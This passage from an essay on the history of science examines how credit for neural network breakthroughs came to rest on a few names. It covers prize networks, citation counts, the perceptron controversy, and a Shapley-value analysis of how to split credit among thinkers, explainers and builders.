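A shortage of places also concentrates credit. The French Academy has only 40 seats, so Merton said that people who deserved one and never got it, such as Descartes and Molière, occupied the "41st chair". He thought the Nobel Prize seldom goes to poor work but inevitably misses a lot of work as good as the work it rewards. Fukushima, Hochreiter and several others are in the 41st chair for the largest neural network prizes, though not always for lack of places, since the Queen Elizabeth Prize left three places unfilled.

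More prizes have not stopped credit from collecting on a few names. *Scientific prize network predicts who pushes the boundaries of science* (Ma and Uzzi, 2018) covers 3,062 prizes and 10,455 winners over more than a century. Organisations gave about 20 prizes a year at the start of that period and more than 350 at the end. But the number of winners grew more slowly, and after 1985 a smaller group won a larger share of the prizes. Of all the winners, 64.1% won at least two different prizes and 13.7% won five or more.

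Ma and Uzzi also traced the advisers and co-authors of 2,034 winners. They linked two winners if one had trained the other or they had written a paper together. Of the winners, 1,504 (74%) belonged to a single connected network. The three Turing laureates are linked in both ways.

The 74% is less surprising than it sounds, because chains of co-authors connect nearly everyone in most large fields, winners or not, and the researchers could trace only people with well-documented careers. Their statistical model is more informative. Among people who had already won one prize, those with a prizewinning adviser or student were more likely to win another, after allowing for citations and the prestige of their university. Those with a prizewinning co-author were less likely to win another, perhaps because committees could not tell who had done the work. The three laureates avoided this disadvantage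 by winning as a group.

None of this proves that winners owe their prizes to their connections. Good advisers attract good students, and may also teach them how to choose important problems. *The distinctive innovation patterns and network embeddedness of scientific prizewinners* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared winners with other scientists who had equally good records up to the year of the prize. The winners' papers had become more innovative about five years before the prize. Their collaborations were also shorter, and their co-authors had fewer contacts in common. This suggests that committees reward something besides membership of a circle. It also makes Hinton, LeCun and Bengio look unusual, because they had worked with one another, on and off, for decades.

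Prizes may also direct attention towards a subject. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) found that topics associated with a prize went on to produce 40% more papers and attract 37% more newcomers than similar topics without one. Deep learning, however, had already been growing rapidly for six years when ACM announced its award.

### What names and citation counts record

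In 1980 the statistician Stephen Stigler proposed that "no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer". LITFL's *Stigler's Law of Eponymy* explains that he credited the idea to Merton so that his law would apply to itself.

Stigler's law, taken literally, hardly applies to neural networks, because most of the techniques have descriptive names such as backpropagation and long short-term memory. The Hopfield network fits the law, at least for the basic idea, which Amari published first. The Boltzmann machine fits it in an odd way, since the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann died decades before anyone built one. AlexNet is an exception because it is named after Alex Krizhevsky, who wrote the code, although the prizes went to Hinton.

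The name of a result can also change to credit earlier work. In a comment on an essay by Dettmers, Murray Frank gives the example of a standard optimisation theorem that Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker published in 1951. People later realised that it was in William Karush's 1939 master's thesis, and many textbooks now call it the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker theorem. Linnainmaa and Hochreiter also put their main results in student theses, but neither technique was named after a person, so there was no name to correct.

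Citation counts support different conclusions depending on whether one compares papers or people. The people ACM left out do very well when one compares individual papers. By 2025 Google Scholar showed more than 100,000 citations for the 1997 LSTM paper and more than 200,000 for ResNet, and no laureate co-wrote either. The laureates do better in total citations per person, and Bengio's total passed a million in late 2025.

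Google Scholar counts each citation of a paper toward every author's total, so a citation of the GAN paper counts for Goodfellow, Bengio and six other people. The head of a large laboratory is an author on hundreds of papers, many of them written mostly by students. A large total is good evidence that someone ran a productive group, but weaker evidence that they had the ideas.

Publication date also affects credit, because the field was far larger in 2015 than in 1991. A 2015 paper could collect more citations in three years than an older paper had in twenty, so Schmidhuber's three-year citation ranking favours recent work in fast-growing fields.

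Citation counts understate the influence of the most successful ideas, because researchers stop citing a method once it is standard in textbooks and software packages. Few people who train a network today cite anyone for backpropagation. A citation made out of politeness also counts as much as a citation to work the paper relied on. And people cite papers they have seen others cite, so the counts already reflect the Matthew effect.

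Some researchers have tried to find better ways to calculate credit from citation data. Nautilus' *The Problem with Scientific Credit* describes an algorithm that picked out Douglas Prasher as deserving a Nobel Prize. Prasher had isolated the gene for a glowing jellyfish protein, but by the time the algorithm identified him, three other people had won the 2008 chemistry prize for work on that protein. When the researchers looked for Prasher, they found that he had no university post and had published nothing for almost ten years.

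### Why these three?

The general theories predict that a few people will get most of the credit, but not which people. Schmidhuber was also a professor with a productive laboratory and well-cited papers, so fame and seniority do not fully explain why he got less credit.

The three laureates received more credit partly because they were visibly a group. The CIFAR programme gave the revival of neural networks a name, a leader and a list of members, which made the group easy to describe and nominate. Amari, Fukushima, Werbos and Hochreiter had no common organisation. They worked in different countries and decades, and some barely knew of one another's results.

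Employers also helped concentrate credit on a few names. When the award was announced, Hinton was at Google, LeCun was at Facebook, and Bengio advised Microsoft, according to Communications of the ACM. Former students took the methods into the same companies. But commercial use alone does not bring an inventor credit. Google and Facebook also used LSTM on an enormous scale, yet Hochreiter did not become a public figure. Companies have good reason to publicise their own scientists but little reason to publicise those in Austria or Switzerland.

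Language is only part of the explanation. Linnainmaa, Hochreiter and Zhang had few early readers, partly because they did not write in English. But LeCun's first paper on backpropagation was in French, and ACM still credited him for his early version of it. He had since moved to Toronto and then Bell Labs, where he could explain his work in person and in English to influential people in the field. Moving to North America probably helped him more than publishing in English would have.

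Geography also distorts the history of neural networks in the 1970s. The story that almost everyone had abandoned them fits American AI laboratories best, and those laboratories have had a large influence on how people tell the history. Olazaran's list of people who kept working on neural networks includes Teuvo Kohonen, Christoph von der Malsburg and Hinton in Europe, Amari and Fukushima in Japan, and Stephen Grossberg and James Anderson in the United States. Much of their research was closer to psychology and brain science than to AI.

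Expensive computing certainly delayed some ideas. Three decades of progress in hardware separated Fukushima's convolutional networks from those of Ciresan's group. By the time a method becomes affordable, its inventor may have retired or changed subjects, and the credit goes to whoever is working on it then. But the price of computing does not explain every delay. Papert pointed out in 1988 that the famous experiments on backpropagation ran on small computers and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". He was a critic of neural networks and wanted to make the new work look unimpressive, but he was probably right about the computers, since those networks were tiny. No one in 1970 had the method, the interest and some encouragement together.

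Finally, journalists like stories about founders, and the laureates had a good one. The Communications article calls them "academic heretics who turned out to be right". LeCun told the magazine that one of Hinton's early papers used coded language to get around the taboo on neural networks. Such details are memorable and may well be true. Seppo Linnainmaa, who studied rounding errors as a student in Finland, does not fit a story about heretics because he was not persecuted and was not trying to build an intelligent machine.

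### The perceptron controversy

A story about heretics also requires persecutors, and people usually give that role to Minsky and Papert because of their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. In *One AI or Many?*, an essay on the website Daily Papert, Papert complained that the standard history had given him a role in a "romantic story" that sounded like a fairy tale. Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved, shows that the real dispute lasted longer and had more to do with money.

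Frank Rosenblatt had attended the same New York high school as Minsky. He announced the perceptron in 1958 with much publicity, and one rival called him "a press agent's dream". Minsky at first did not believe Rosenblatt's claim that the machine would learn to recognise patterns after a finite number of adjustments. When the claim proved correct, Minsky began to wonder what such a machine could not learn. The two men argued so fiercely at conferences that other researchers remembered their arguments as a spectator sport.

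Minsky and Papert began their book around 1963. Both later admitted that funding was one of their motives. Minsky said neural network researchers were trying to get money for bigger machines that did not seem to be going anywhere. Papert recalled "some hostility" behind the work, and thought money and effort were going to waste on misleading applications. Their own approach, symbolic AI, which represented knowledge as explicit symbols and rules, competed for the same funding.

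Olazaran shows that neural network research was already in serious trouble by the mid-1960s, before the publication of *Perceptrons* (1969), the book many people later blamed for stopping it. Nobody could train networks with several layers, and the existing machines did badly on harder tasks. Minsky's arguments had also been circulating for years before the book came out, so it completed a decline that was already under way. Its proofs applied only to networks with one layer, and it offered little more than a pessimistic guess about deeper ones. Rosenblatt drowned in 1971 and could not lead a reply.

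In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran argues that the official history treated Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* as a verdict on all neural networks because symbolic AI had won the argument and controlled the resources. That history changed when the balance of power shifted. In 1981 Minsky still said with some pride that thousands of papers on perceptrons had appeared until "our book put a stop to those". By 1988, when neural networks were fashionable again, Papert stressed that more than half of the book was about things perceptrons could do. Minsky reportedly told a conference that he regretted the book's chilling effect.

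Olazaran goes too far when he treats technical superiority as purely a result of winning such a dispute. The proofs about single layers were correct regardless of who had funding, and neural networks came back in the 1980s partly because researchers could finally train several layers. He is much more convincing on how people drew a sweeping conclusion from a narrow proof, since that conclusion didn't follow from any theorem.

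He also argues that the credit a result brings depends partly on how well known the question is. By attacking neural networks so thoroughly, Minsky and Papert told everyone which problem to solve. After 1969, anyone who could train a multilayer network had an answer to a famous objection. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams gave that answer in 1986 and became famous for it. Linnainmaa had published the same calculation to answer a question about rounding errors, which few people in AI were asking.

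### Ideas, explanations and working systems

Like the winners of a dispute, an advocate of strict priority can use his position to get the history he wants. Tim Dettmers describes one case, though this is only his side of the story. As a master's student in Lugano, Switzerland, he wrote an introduction to deep learning for the chip company NVIDIA, with a short history that credited the researchers he thought had had the most impact. According to Dettmers, his adviser, whom he does not name, believed that only the first publication counted and scolded him for his view in front of the class. Dettmers rewrote the history to please him and was ashamed of the result. He did not blog again for two years, and he had to find a new adviser.

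In his 2017 essay, Dettmers defended his view with thought experiments. In the first, someone has every idea in deep learning but cannot communicate. Nobody could know about the ideas, so Dettmers gives this person no credit. He then adds a second person, who has no ideas but can understand the first and explain everything to the world. Neither achieves anything without the other, so he splits the credit equally. If nobody can make the ideas work until a third person writes the code, each of the three gets a third.

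An anonymous critic on Reddit objected that scientists honour Einstein for general relativity, not the people who explain it on television. Dettmers agreed that the person who has an idea first is its discoverer, but said he was asking who deserves credit for its effect on the world. He argued that someone who locks a notebook of brilliant ideas in a drawer and dies has almost no effect.

This distinction removes much of the apparent disagreement. But it also matters how easily someone else could replace each of the three people, so equal thirds do not follow just from all three being necessary. Another reader, Rein Halbersma, suggested using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. Suppose the contributors arrive one at a time in random order, and the person whose arrival completes the team gets all the credit. Each person's share is their average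 credit over all possible orders. With one thinker, one explainer and one builder, each arrives last in a third of the orders, so Dettmers's equal split is correct.

Merton would expect several people to have the idea independently, and that changes the result. If there are two thinkers and the team needs only one of them, the four people can arrive in 24 possible orders. A given thinker completes the team only by arriving third, after the explainer and the builder, which happens in two of those orders.

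| Independent thinkers | Share of each thinker | Share of the explainer | Share of the builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 47.6% | 47.6% |

Because backpropagation had so many discoverers, this rule would give nearly all the credit for it to the people who explained it and made it work. LeCun might like that result, but the rule would also reduce the credit given to builders. IDSIA and Hinton's group both built fast convolutional networks that won contests, so each was partly replaceable and would receive a smaller share.

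The formula also doesn't account for who came first. Someone who published an idea in 1970 gets the same share as someone who had it in 1985, although the later person could have saved the effort by reading the earlier paper. Scientists reward priority partly to encourage people to publish early, so that others can build on a result instead of rediscovering it.
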